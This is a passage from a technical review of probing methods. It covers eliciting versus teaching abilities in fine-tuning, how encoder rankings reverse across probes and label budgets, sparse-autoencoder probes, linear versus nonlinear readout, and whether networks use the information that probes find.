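### Eliciting an ability and teaching a new one

Donoway and colleagues designed the excess for fine-tuning. Two models can score equally badly on a task before fine-tuning even though one already has the ability and only needs to be shown what to do. *Bits That Count* points out that the difference matters for safety, because a dangerous ability a model already has poses a different risk from one it lacks.

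If the model already has the ability, a few examples should be enough to select it and later examples should add little, so the excess per example should fall from the start. If the model has to learn many components, as in the task with K concepts, the excess per example should rise at first.

Donoway and colleagues report this difference in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a 1-billion-parameter model trained on simple stories. When they shuffled the labels, the excess fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count* finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, in many cases only a few bits from a single example.

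The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then fine-tuned it on a related task. The related task then showed the pattern of elicitation, and the amount of information required fell by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the researchers controlled what the model knew beforehand, they didn't have to infer it from the speed of learning.

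Other studies use different measures and find a similar contrast. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) fixes a target performance, as Whitney and colleagues do, and estimates the length of the shortest program that reaches it with the help of a given model. After pretraining, strong performance often required a program of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, less than a kilobyte was enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits how many weights training can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

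For single facts, *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a model on medical terms paired with their identifiers. The best predictor of how fast the model learned a pair was whether, before fine-tuning, it already had some knowledge of that pair that didn't reliably show in its standard answers.

Donoway and colleagues also divide the excess by the number of trainable parameters. They are interested in adapters, small sets of new weights that researchers train while keeping the original weights frozen. Adapters begin to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when the model already has the ability, and above 1 bit per parameter when it has to learn it. For an adapter with a million parameters, these thresholds are 10,000 to 100,000 bits and more than a million bits, respectively.

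The higher threshold is close to estimates of how much a parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?*, measured a couple of bits per trainable parameter in adapters. The lower threshold is at least ten times smaller than either figure, so an adapter that fails at that threshold has probably not run out of storage. Donoway and colleagues do not establish what causes either threshold.

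The excess per example can fall during teaching as well as during elicitation. A model that has to learn a new ability may first pick up the answer format, and in Donoway and colleagues' analysis this can make the excess per example fall before it rises. If the dataset ends during the fall, teaching looks like elicitation. A small total excess supports a claim of elicitation only if the model also improves a lot on the task, because a model that learned nothing has a small excess too.

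### From a frozen representation to the whole model

A probe normally starts with random weights and receives a fixed representation R. The number of bits it needs depends on how R represents the label and how the probe learns. In fine-tuning, the online code starts from the model's predictions, so even the first labels can take few bits to encode. The activations also change during training. The excess then measures how much the whole model had to learn and doesn't show which layer held the information.

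The two measurements can therefore give different results for the same model. A fresh probe on a middle layer may need thousands of labels to learn to compute something that the later layers already compute, while fine-tuning only has to train the model to output it. Conversely, a linear probe might quickly learn to predict a label from a middle layer even though the model never uses that information, and fine-tuning would then have to build a path from that layer to the output.

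*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) treats fine-tuning as training a linear readout on a fixed encoder, starting from weights that already fit the pretraining data. The readout has the same form as a linear probe, but the cost of reaching the target loss also depends on how much the new labels differ from the old predictions.

Researchers could use this intermediate case to find out why fine-tuning lowers the surplus. They would send the same labels in the same order three times, first with a fresh probe on the frozen final layer, then with the model's own output weights on that layer, and then with the whole model trainable. If all three runs reach the same target loss, any drop in surplus from the first run to the second would come from the existing output weights, and any further drop in the third would come from training the earlier layers.

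## Comparing representations across probes and label budgets

Even with an agreed target loss, how two representations rank can depend on the probe and the number of training labels. The invented figures below give an example. The label's entropy is 1 bit, so the number of bits a probe extracts, shown in each entry, is 1 minus its test loss. The two-layer probe has one hidden layer.

| Probe | A: 100 labels | A: 10,000 labels | B: 100 labels | B: 10,000 labels |
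|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Two-layer | 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.05 | 0.90 |

With 100 labels, A is far better than B, and the linear probe is the better choice for A. The two-layer probe overfits, so it loses 0.15 bits on A and does worse on B than simply predicting the base rates.

With 10,000 labels and a linear probe, A still leads, 0.62 bits to 0.10. A is therefore the right choice for someone who has plenty of labels but needs a linear probe, perhaps because the probe has to run on every output of a model and must use little compute.

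With 10,000 labels and a two-layer probe, B scores higher, at 0.90 bits to 0.64. B therefore suits someone who has that many labels and can use any probe. This result also matters to anyone checking whether B reveals a private label, because a linear probe would have missed nearly all of the label information in B.

Both results are lower bounds, so A encodes between 0.64 and 1 bit and B between 0.90 and 1 bit. Because these ranges overlap, the table doesn't show that B encodes more than A.

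A common way to check a ranking is to change one factor at a time, but here that would miss a reversal. With a linear probe and 100 labels, A leads B by 0.50 bits. A leads by 0.52 bits with more labels and by 0.45 bits with the richer probe. B leads only when both change. Averaging the four entries also hides the reversal, because A averages 0.55 bits and B averages 0.25.

Someone who is free to choose the probe should compare the best result on each representation at each budget. A is ahead at 100 labels and B at 10,000, so the curves cross between those budgets. If every curve rose linearly with the logarithm of n, they would cross at about 2,300 labels. Real curves are seldom that regular, so it is worth training a few probes at nearby budgets before relying on this estimate.

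### Pixels against learned features

Published comparisons of image encoders contain reversals like this one. The comparisons below date from 2019 to 2023, so their rankings are out of date. All of them use ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

In *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, Hénaff, Srinivas and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder called CPC without labels by having it predict the representations of some patches of an image from those of others. They then froze the encoder and trained a very high-capacity probe, an 11-block convolutional network, on its output. They did the same with two other encoders, BigBiGAN and AMDIM, and compared all three with the best network they could train directly on the pixels. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the right class is among the five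 the network ranks most likely.

| Input to the classifier | 1% of labels | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 44.1 | 83.9 | 95.2 |
| BigBiGAN | 55.2 | 78.8 | 87.0 |
| AMDIM | 67.4 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| CPC | 77.1 | 90.5 | 96.2 |

With 1% of the labels, about 13 images per class, the pixels give the lowest accuracy. They do better than BigBiGAN with 10% of the labels, and better than AMDIM as well with all of them. No encoder can encode more about the class than the pixels do, so the pixels should eventually give the highest accuracy, given enough labels and a good enough classifier. With all 1.28 million labels they are still a point below CPC, which suggests that even that many were too few for the pixel network to learn everything it could. The different classifiers probably don't explain the gap, because the whole CPC stack also reached 95.2% when Hénaff and colleagues trained it on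 labels alone.

The three encoders keep the same order throughout, and also under a linear probe with all the labels, where top-1 accuracy is 71.5% for CPC, 68.1% for AMDIM and 61.3% for BigBiGAN. A fourth method, which learns by predicting how far an image has been rotated, is less accurate than BigBiGAN under the linear probe but slightly more accurate with 1% of the labels. Its two results come from different networks, so this is weak evidence that the order reverses.

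### Masked autoencoders and richer probes

Changing the probe has a larger effect on masked autoencoders. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hid 75% of the patches in each image, gave the rest to an encoder, and trained a second network, the decoder, to reconstruct the missing pixels from the encoder's output. They then discarded the decoder. The main alternative at the time was contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and different vectors to different images. MoCo v3 was trained this way.

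The table compares four encoders of the same size, ViT-Base. The linear results come from *Stare at What You See* (2022), which collected them from the original papers. The other column gives the accuracy that He and colleagues report after training the whole network on the labels.

| Encoder | Linear probe | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| Masked autoencoder | 68.0 | 83.6 |
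| BEiT | 56.7 | 83.2 |

The encoders differ by up to 21.5 points under a linear probe, but by at most 0.8 points after full training. DINO falls from first place to last. The order in the right-hand column is uncertain, though, because *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) lists DINO at 83.6%, level with the masked autoencoder. The finding that the gaps nearly disappear is more reliable than the order.

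Full training changes the encoder so much that its accuracy is weak evidence about the frozen representation. He et al. therefore also tried training only the last few blocks of the ViT-Large encoder, which has 24 blocks. A linear probe on the masked autoencoder reached 73.5% accuracy. Training half of the last block raised this to 79.1%, and training the whole block raised it to 81.0%. MoCo v3 was more accurate than the masked autoencoder with a linear probe but less accurate once any block was trained, trailing by 2.6 points with four blocks.

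*Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (2022) found the same pattern with an encoder that combines the two approaches. MoCo v3 beat this encoder under a linear probe. With one block trained, the combined encoder beat MoCo v3 by 3.8 points and the ordinary masked autoencoder by 2.5, so the ordinary masked autoencoder beat MoCo v3 by 1.3 points.

Training the last block amounts to training a one-block probe on the previous block's output, initialized with the encoder's own weights. It therefore changes the layer, the probe family and the initial weights at once. A stricter test would train a new, randomly initialized block on the frozen final output of each encoder.

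Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2023), in *Towards Democratizing Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*, kept the encoder frozen. On SimCLR, a contrastive encoder, their best small-scale run reached 65.6% accuracy with a linear probe and 68.5% with a nonlinear one. Even with all the ImageNet labels, the nonlinear probe peaked after a few passes through the data and then overfitted, but the linear probe never overfitted. Bordes and colleagues therefore recommend regularisation or early stopping. Without them, the difference between the linear and nonlinear results depends partly on how long the researcher trains the nonlinear probe.

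### Why training can leave information in a nonlinear form

The decoder seems to account for much of the masked autoencoder's poor linear result. When He and colleagues reduced it from eight blocks to one, linear accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy after full training fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. They explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction. A deep decoder can handle reconstruction so that the encoder's output stays more abstract, but with a shallow decoder the encoder's own last layers have to do it. Full training repurposes those layers, whereas a linear probe uses their output unchanged.

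The decoder is also nonlinear, so training does not require the encoder to represent an object's class linearly. Contrastive training does encourage a linear form, because it compares images by the dot product of their vectors, the same operation a linear probe uses. Dubois and colleagues give this difference as a likely reason that generative encoders do badly under linear probes.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) tested the effect of a nonlinear readout in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*. They trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, replacing its usual linear output layer with a network that had a hidden layer. The output network reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe trained on the same activations reached about 20% (guessing would give about 1%). In some runs, the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too.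 A nonlinear readout therefore allows a network to store information in a form that linear probes can't use, but doesn't require it to.

### Reversals under one linear probe

The order can also change when the probe family stays the same. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* introduces MSN, an encoder trained to give a partly masked image the same representation as the complete image. The table compares it with DINO, which matches different views of an image without masking patches, and iBOT, which adds a separate objective for individual patches. All three use the small ViT-S/16 architecture. Each entry is the percent accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen encoder.

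| Encoder | All labels | 1% of labels | Five per class | Two per class | One per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.0 | 64.5 | 58.5 | 48.9 | 38.9 |
| iBOT | 77.9 | 65.9 | 59.9 | 50.8 | 40.4 |
| MSN | 76.9 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 55.8 | 47.1 |

MSN ranks last with all the labels and first with 1% or fewer. With one label per class it leads iBOT by 6.7 points, and the results varied by no more than half a point across three random choices of labelled images. Its one-point deficit with all the labels is less certain. Dubois and colleagues point out that earlier work on DINO raised full-label accuracy by joining the outputs of several blocks. If the published full-label results used this method, the extra dimensions it adds may explain some of the difference.

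The largest masked autoencoder, ViT-Huge, is an extreme case. With all the labels, a linear probe on it reaches 76.6%, almost the same as on the small MSN encoder. With five labels per class, it reaches only 32.8%, while MSN reaches 62.8%. Part of this 30-point gap may come from ViT-Huge's much larger vectors, but the full-label results alone gave no sign of the gap.

With this few labels, masked autoencoders do poorly even with richer probes. Training the last block helped the smaller ones but overfitted badly on ViT-Huge. With five labels per class, the ViT-Base masked autoencoder reached only 40.5% even with its last block trained, while a linear probe on an MSN encoder of the same architecture reached 65.5%. After full training with all the labels, the masked autoencoder reaches 83.6% and the MSN encoder 83.4%. The masked autoencoder thus resembles representation B in the invented table,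 which was useful only with both a rich probe and many labels.

### Splitting the error into parts

Dubois and colleagues grouped encoders by architecture and training data, and in none of the five groups was the most accurate encoder with all the labels also the most accurate with three labels per class. Among ResNet-50 encoders, DINO beat MoCo v3 by 74.2% to 73.7% with all the labels but lost by 35.9% to 40.4% with three per class. Among all encoders, CLIP was best with all the labels, scoring 85.0% to a large MSN encoder's 79.9%, but the MSN encoder was best with three per class, scoring 69.8% to CLIP's 62.9%.

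To explain such reversals, Dubois and colleagues split the error of a linear probe into four parts. They need four error rates:

1. the training error of a network with the encoder's architecture, trained on the labels from the start;
2. the training error of a linear probe on the frozen encoder;
3. the probe's error on images that the encoder saw in its own training but the probe did not;
4. the probe's error on test images that neither has seen.

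The first rate is the approximation error, which is high if the architecture can't do the task. The other three parts are the increases from each rate to the next. The increase from the first to the second is the usability error, which comes from information that is missing or that a linear probe can't use. The increase from the second to the third is the probe generalisation error, which comes from training the probe on limited labels. The increase from the third to the fourth is the encoder generalisation error, which comes from training the encoder on limited images.

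Suppose the four rates are 1%, 15%, 24% and 26% for encoder X, and 1%, 21%, 24% and 26% for encoder Y. Both have a test error of 26%, but X has a usability error of 14 points and a probe generalisation error of 9 points, while Y's are 20 and 3 points. Y is likely to do better with few labels because less of its error depends on how many labels the probe is trained on, while X has more to gain if more labels become available.

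Two useless encoders show why the two errors often trade off. One gives every image the same vector, so the probe performs equally badly on training images and new images, and all of its error is usability error. The other gives each training image its own dimension, so a linear probe can fit every training label but learns nothing about new images.

Usability had been the largest source of error in the best encoders of earlier years, but this error fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, and probe generalisation then became the largest source. Encoder generalisation error stayed small. A formula with two fitted parameters predicted accuracy from these errors and the number of labels, and explained 94% of the variance at label budgets left out of the fit. A researcher can therefore get some idea of an encoder's few-label performance from a full-label experiment.

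Encoders trained on more crops of each image had lower usability error and often lower probe generalisation error. So did encoders trained with a larger projection head, an extra network that researchers remove after training. Dubois and colleagues trained only 14 of their 169 encoders themselves and warn that the other comparisons don't establish causes.

The estimates are biased because they take the probe's training error as its error with unlimited labels. A linear probe from 2,048 activations to 1,000 classes has about 2 million weights, more than the number of ImageNet images, so a weakly regularised one could overfit a lot. Overfitting makes usability look better, and probe generalisation worse, than they are. The method also requires the probe's training images to come from the encoder's training set, which rules out most tests on a new dataset.

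### Sparse-autoencoder features with few labels

In language models, sparse autoencoders seemed a promising way to make labels easier to learn from a few examples. Each feature they produce is meant to correspond to one concept, so if a label is close to one of those concepts, a probe should need very few examples to learn it.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by choosing probes as a practitioner would. For each of 113 labels, they trained five kinds of probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and multilayer networks. They chose the probe with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then repeated the selection with sparse-autoencoder probes added to the candidates.

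With up to 1,024 labels, the procedure chose a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding a candidate can lower the test score because validation scores are noisy, so the procedure sometimes chooses the wrong probe. When labels were scarce or the classes were unbalanced, the procedure chose sparse-autoencoder probes for up to 40 datasets, and the average still didn't improve. Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They also compared eight sparse-autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no significant improvement in the newer ones.

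An earlier report from Anthropic researchers had found a small advantage for sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that its ordinary probes were too weak. Their own probes used only the activations at the last token of a prompt, and there sparse-autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. When they gave the sparse-autoencoder probe the highest value of each feature over all tokens, it won on 19.6%. But this comparison changed two things, because the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. They therefore added an ordinary probe that also used every token. It has two trained vectors, q and v, and its score is

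Σₜ aₜ · (xₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

and xₜ is the activation vector at token t. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v reads the label from it. With this attention probe among the candidates, the sparse-autoencoder probes won on 8.7% of datasets. More than half of their apparent wins had come from seeing more tokens.

Sparse-autoencoder probes also did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English prompts, but only 0.64 in French translations. The probes' one clear success was on a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with some wrong labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels, and on those sentences a single feature agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did. A probe with one input has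 little capacity to fit wrong labels. But the single feature and logistic regression had about the same accuracy over all sentences, so the single feature must have done worse on the rest.

Later evidence hasn't overturned this result. Kantamneni and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which sparse-autoencoder probes using many tokens beat ordinary probes, but the ordinary probes again used a single token. In February 2026, Saurez and colleagues still cited the finding that sparse-autoencoder features don't consistently beat simple linear probes. In their own experiments, these features aligned with the directions of the words that name a class. This supports using the features to interpret a model, even if they give a probe no advantage.

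### Trained and random encoders in particle physics

Sometimes representations rank in the same order whichever probe a researcher uses, which makes the conclusion much stronger. Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues (2026), in *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments*, studied time projection chambers, gas-filled detectors that record a charged particle's path as a set of points in space. They compared two encoders that each turn an event into 512 numbers. One is a convolutional ResNet with 21.4 million parameters. The other, based on PointNet, has 83,840 parameters. It processes each point separately, then keeps the highest value of each feature across all points.

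One task was to sort 2,458 events from a beam of oxygen nuclei hitting helium gas into three classes: up to two tracks, three tracks, and four or five tracks. Wheeler and colleagues trained the encoders on a simpler version with two classes, froze them, and trained two probes for the three-class task. One was a linear support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible gap. The other used a radial-basis-function kernel, which measures how close events are and allows curved boundaries. The table gives accuracy in percent. Always choosing the most common class gives 48.2%.

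| Encoder | Linear probe | Kernel probe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, random weights | 60.1 | 66.5 |
| ResNet, trained | 70.1 | 78.2 |
| PointNet, random weights | 80.1 | 83.9 |
| PointNet, trained | 83.5 | 88.9 |

Under both probes, a PointNet with random weights outperformed a trained ResNet 250 times its size. For this task, the choice of architecture mattered more than training. Wheeler and colleagues used the same probe settings everywhere, so tuning might narrow the gap. They also didn't vary the number of labels.

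They also claim more generally that, with a linear probe, architecture contributed more than training in all 16 of their comparisons. This depends on their measure, macro-F1, which weights every class equally. Always guessing the most common class gives a very low macro-F1, so almost any probe appears to gain a lot over guessing. By accuracy, training contributed more in two of the 16 comparisons. Both test the ResNet on distinguishing three tracks from four in a boron experiment. Guessing gives 51.7% accuracy, the random ResNet 52.1%, and the trained ones 62.7% and 64.3%, so nearly all of the improvement came from training.

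The kernel probe did change one conclusion. On a task with magnesium decays, a linear probe reached 97.8% on a ResNet trained in the same experiment and 94.5% on one trained with a different detector, which suggests that changing detectors lowers accuracy. With the kernel probe, the two reached 98.0% and 98.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. The ResNet trained with the other detector kept the information needed to tell the decays apart, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't fully use.

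## Deciding what a probe result shows about the network

The magnesium result is easy to interpret, but other results have more possible explanations. The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on which probes extracted the label and how many labeled examples those probes needed.

### Four patterns of results

If every probe extracts the label, even a linear one trained with few labels, the most we can conclude is that the representation encodes the label in an easily accessible form for inputs like those in the test set. The probe may still be reading something else that usually accompanies the label. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes a test in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Accuracy was between 72% and 97%, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, in some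 cases to below chance. The probes had probably learned a feature that goes with truth only in statements without "not". Testing on data where the label and the other feature don't occur together can rule out such a feature. The label may also be just as easy to read from the raw input or from an untrained network, in which case the result is little evidence of what the network learned.

If only rich probes with many labels succeed, the representation encodes at least as much as the best of them extracts, in a form that the simpler probes couldn't fully use. Before accepting this, researchers should check that they trained the linear probe properly and that no other definition of the label makes it linearly decodable. Barez and colleagues add that a very flexible probe may seem to construct a property from random noise, probably because the test set is too small. Suppose a researcher tests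 50 probes on the same 100 examples and reports the best score. If every probe guesses independently between two equally common labels, this score has about a 76% chance of being at least 60%. With 10,000 examples, the chance is practically zero.

If a simple probe succeeds only with many labels, the probe can express a good rule, but its training algorithm needs many examples to find it. The cause could be how the representation arranges the information, a large number of dimensions, poor regularisation or a label that covers many different kinds of case. The probe may also be learning the label piecemeal from the input, as Zhang and Bowman suspected of the probe on their untrained network.

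When no probe succeeds, researchers can safely conclude only that these probes, trained in this way on this many labels, didn't find the information. Yetman calls a probe's failure poor evidence of absence, but later treats the failure of every attempted probe as strong, though defeasible, evidence of it. The later claim is too strong, because every probe in a set trained by gradient descent can miss a parity label that the representation determines exactly. Researchers can measure how sensitive their probes are by planting a label of similar difficulty in the activations and checking whether the probes find it. To establish that the information is absent, they need an argument about how the network computed the representation, for example that the relevant part of the input never reached it.

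### Recovering what a linear method removed

Linear removal methods make it easy to mistake inaccessible information for absent information. Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, studied networks that predict properties of molecules. Steier wanted to know how much they encode about a molecule's geometry beyond its composition, meaning which elements it contains and in what proportions. For 2,000 molecules, Steier used linear regression to predict the activations X from six composition features Z, and kept only what the regression couldn't explain:

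X_rest = X − Zβ.

As a check, Steier probed the remainder for average atomic mass, which is a weighted sum of the elements' proportions. The table gives R², the share of the variance in atomic mass that each probe explained. Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and boosted trees combine many small decision trees into a nonlinear predictor.

| Network | Ridge regression | Boosted trees |
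|---|---|---|
| MACE, pretrained on diverse materials | −0.003 | 0.95 |
| ANI-2x | −0.002 | 0.93 |
| ViSNet | −0.003 | 0.89 |
| SchNet | −0.003 | 0.85 |
| MACE, trained on small molecules | −0.003 | 0.71 |
| DimeNet++ | −0.003 | 0.68 |

A small example shows how both columns can be right. Let c be −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal chance, and let a network's only activation be c³. The best linear prediction of c³ from c is 3.4c, so the remainder is c³ − 3.4c, which equals −1.2, 2.4, −2.4 and 1.2 for the four values of c. The remainder has zero correlation with c, so a linear probe on it does no better than always guessing the average. But the four remainders are all different, so a decision tree can recover c from them exactly.

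Steier calls the tree scores inflated and recommends linear probes after this kind of removal. That makes sense for Steier's purpose, because a tree that seems to detect geometry might be using leftover composition. But the tree scores also show that the remainder still encodes the atomic mass. The ridge score of zero shows only that linear probes can't recover it.

Steier also compared pairs of molecules with the same formula but different arrangements of atoms, so composition couldn't help any probe. A logistic probe predicted which molecule had the larger HOMO-LUMO gap, an energy difference that depends on a molecule's shape, from the difference between the two molecules' remainders. It was right for 66.5% to 94.6% of the 38,784 pairs, depending on the network. The part of the representation that the regression had attributed to composition is identical for both molecules, so using it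 instead gave an accuracy of 52.5%.

### Linear readout and linear organisation

A successful linear probe shows that some weighted sum of the activations predicts the label. Researchers often go further and conclude that the network organises its representation around that label. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that this doesn't follow. They define the stronger property, a "linear world model", by

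f(x) = Wz + μ + ε,

where f(x) is the activation vector, z lists the factors behind the input (such as the positions of objects in a picture), rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance, and μ is a constant. The remainder ε must be uncorrelated with z and small compared with Wz. In other words, most of the variation in the activations has to follow the factors in a straight line.

A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Each unit in a network with random weights computes a different nonlinear function of the input, and with enough units, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth function. In a simulation with two factors, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units.

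The parity layer (a, b, ab) from the discussion of usable information is a small example of this, since a linear probe recovers the parity of a and b from it exactly. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further tests, two of which show that little of this layer represents parity.

*Reverse predictivity* is the share of the activations' total variance explained by a regression that predicts them from the factors. Parity is uncorrelated with a and with b but explains a third of the variance of ab, which is 1/11, or 9%, of the total. A single factor can explain at most the share of variance along the layer's direction of greatest variance, which here is 58%. Parity therefore reaches 16% of the maximum. Dividing by this maximum makes scores comparable between networks whose variance is spread differently.

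*Spectral concentration* takes as many leading directions of variance as there are independent factors, and averages the share of each direction's variance that the factors explain linearly. For the parity layer, this is a single direction, and parity explains about 6% of its variance.

*Transfer* means training a probe under one condition and testing it under another. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same scenes in two visual styles, trained probes to locate people and animals in one style, and tested the probes on the other.

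They applied the tests to DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels. On its summary vector, linear probes explained 88% of the variance in the positions. The positions explained 18% of the variance in the activations, against 2% for the same network with random weights. For one of the two styles, they also computed the largest share the positions could explain, and there the positions reached 35% of that maximum, against 5% for the random network. With the average of the patch vectors as input, changing the style lowered the correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network. Pretraining had added structure related to position, but most of the variation in the activations reflected something else. Linear probes predicted the positions better from larger DINOv3 models, but the positions explained a smaller share of the variance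 in those models' activations.

A high score doesn't prove that the network has a linear world model for the chosen factors, though a low score rules one out. A network that represents a factor faithfully still scores low if the factor lies along a curve or in a direction with little variance. On two standard benchmarks, the pretrained encoder predicted the factors better than its random version but had lower reverse predictivity, apparently because nearly all the random network's variance lay in a few directions. Whatever else the activations contain, the probe result still shows that the positions are accessible to linear probes.

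The opposite failure happens under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, two independent random bits can share one activation, R = x₁ + 2x₂. R is linear in both bits, and each of its four values (0, 1, 2 and 3) corresponds to one pair of bits. But x₁ alternates between 0 and 1 as R increases, so no single threshold on R can separate the two labels of x₁. The best threshold is right 75% of the time, and a logistic probe extracts only about 0.15 bits of the 1 bit available. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation.

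### One board, two labels

A researcher can also mistake a property of the label for a property of the network. In the Othello model described earlier, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) found that only nonlinear probes could reliably distinguish black pieces from white ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe was enough when they labelled the pieces "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move.

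A linear probe could also find the colour if it were trained and tested only on positions with black to move, since "mine" and "black" then mean the same thing. So when a linear probe fails and a richer one succeeds, it is worth training a separate linear probe for each value of any variable that might flip the label.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. One of their counterexamples to a purely linear account is that some language models place the days of the week around a circle. A straight line can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other days, so "weekend" is linearly accessible. The same seven points also determine whether a day is odd- or even-numbered, but no straight line can separate those two groups.

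### Information that the network doesn't use

A network can hold information in an accessible form and never use it. Suppose its last hidden layer has two activations, u and v, and its output is u. A linear probe can read v without error, but changing v can't affect the output.

Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training data where every example had the same value of a property, so the property couldn't have helped the network with its task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the representations the network learned on this data.

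To find out whether a network uses information, researchers change the activations and watch the output. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues explain, they take the direction w that a probe uses and remove it from each activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w.

For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (3, 4), then h·w = 10 and w·w = 25. Subtracting the part of h that lies along w gives h′ = h − (10/25)w = (0.8, −0.6), and h′·w is zero. If the network does worse with h′ in place of h on a task that needs the property, it was probably using something along w.

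If performance falls, the removal may have damaged other information too. Yetman describes a safeguard from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which is to check that probes for other properties still give about the same predictions afterwards. If performance doesn't change, the network may be using a second copy of the information, another route to the same answer, or a nonlinear trace that the projection left behind, like the atomic mass in Steier's remainders.

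Whether a network uses the information a probe finds can depend on the input. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the Othello model's activations to change a square from "yours" to "mine". The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, which is good evidence that it uses this information. But later in a game, the model often computes its next move before it computes the board, most likely because nearly every empty square is a legal move by then.

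### Does accessibility predict use?

If networks tended to rely on whatever is easiest to extract, description length would help predict their behaviour. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, motivated by a puzzling error in BERT. After training on an entailment task, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the sentences share all their words, even though probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90% accuracy.

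They built tasks with two competing features. The *target* feature always determines the right answer. The *spurious* feature usually accompanies it, but isn't reliable. Training began with examples that had both features or neither, so a model could succeed with either one. Lovering and colleagues then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the examples with counterexamples that had only the spurious feature. They compared the share of counterexamples a model needed before it classified almost perfectly with the ratio

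description length of the spurious feature / description length of the target feature,

which is high when the target is the easier of the two to extract.

They first trained a small recurrent network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, with a description length of 0.29 kbits, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, the description length was 398 kbits, and the network kept making mistakes even with a large share of counterexamples. (The uniform code needs only 200 kbits for those 200,000 labels, so the classifiers trained on the early blocks must have overfitted badly.)

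They then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of target and spurious features. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the smaller the share of counterexamples the models needed. The rank correlation between the ratio and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For some pairs with an easy target, the models ignored the spurious feature without any counterexamples.

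Lovering and colleagues' results are good evidence about which features a model will come to rely on during fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about frozen probes, because they measured description length by training the whole network. So they used how fast a network learns one feature to predict what the same kind of network learns when two compete. In the grammar tasks, they also estimated the target feature's description length by training a classifier to separate examples with both features from those with only the spurious one. A model has to make the same distinction to reject the spurious feature, so some correlation is to be expected. They say they haven't shown that the relationship is causal, and suggest testing this by changing how extractable a feature is before fine-tuning.

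Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2 by reward to continue film reviews positively if the target feature was present and negatively if not. For three increasingly difficult targets, the model needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples before it achieved a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature. Results were mixed on prompts with only the target, so a model can learn not to rely on the spurious feature without learning to rely on the target. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which training failed on prompts with neither feature, so their results cover only runs in which training broadly worked.

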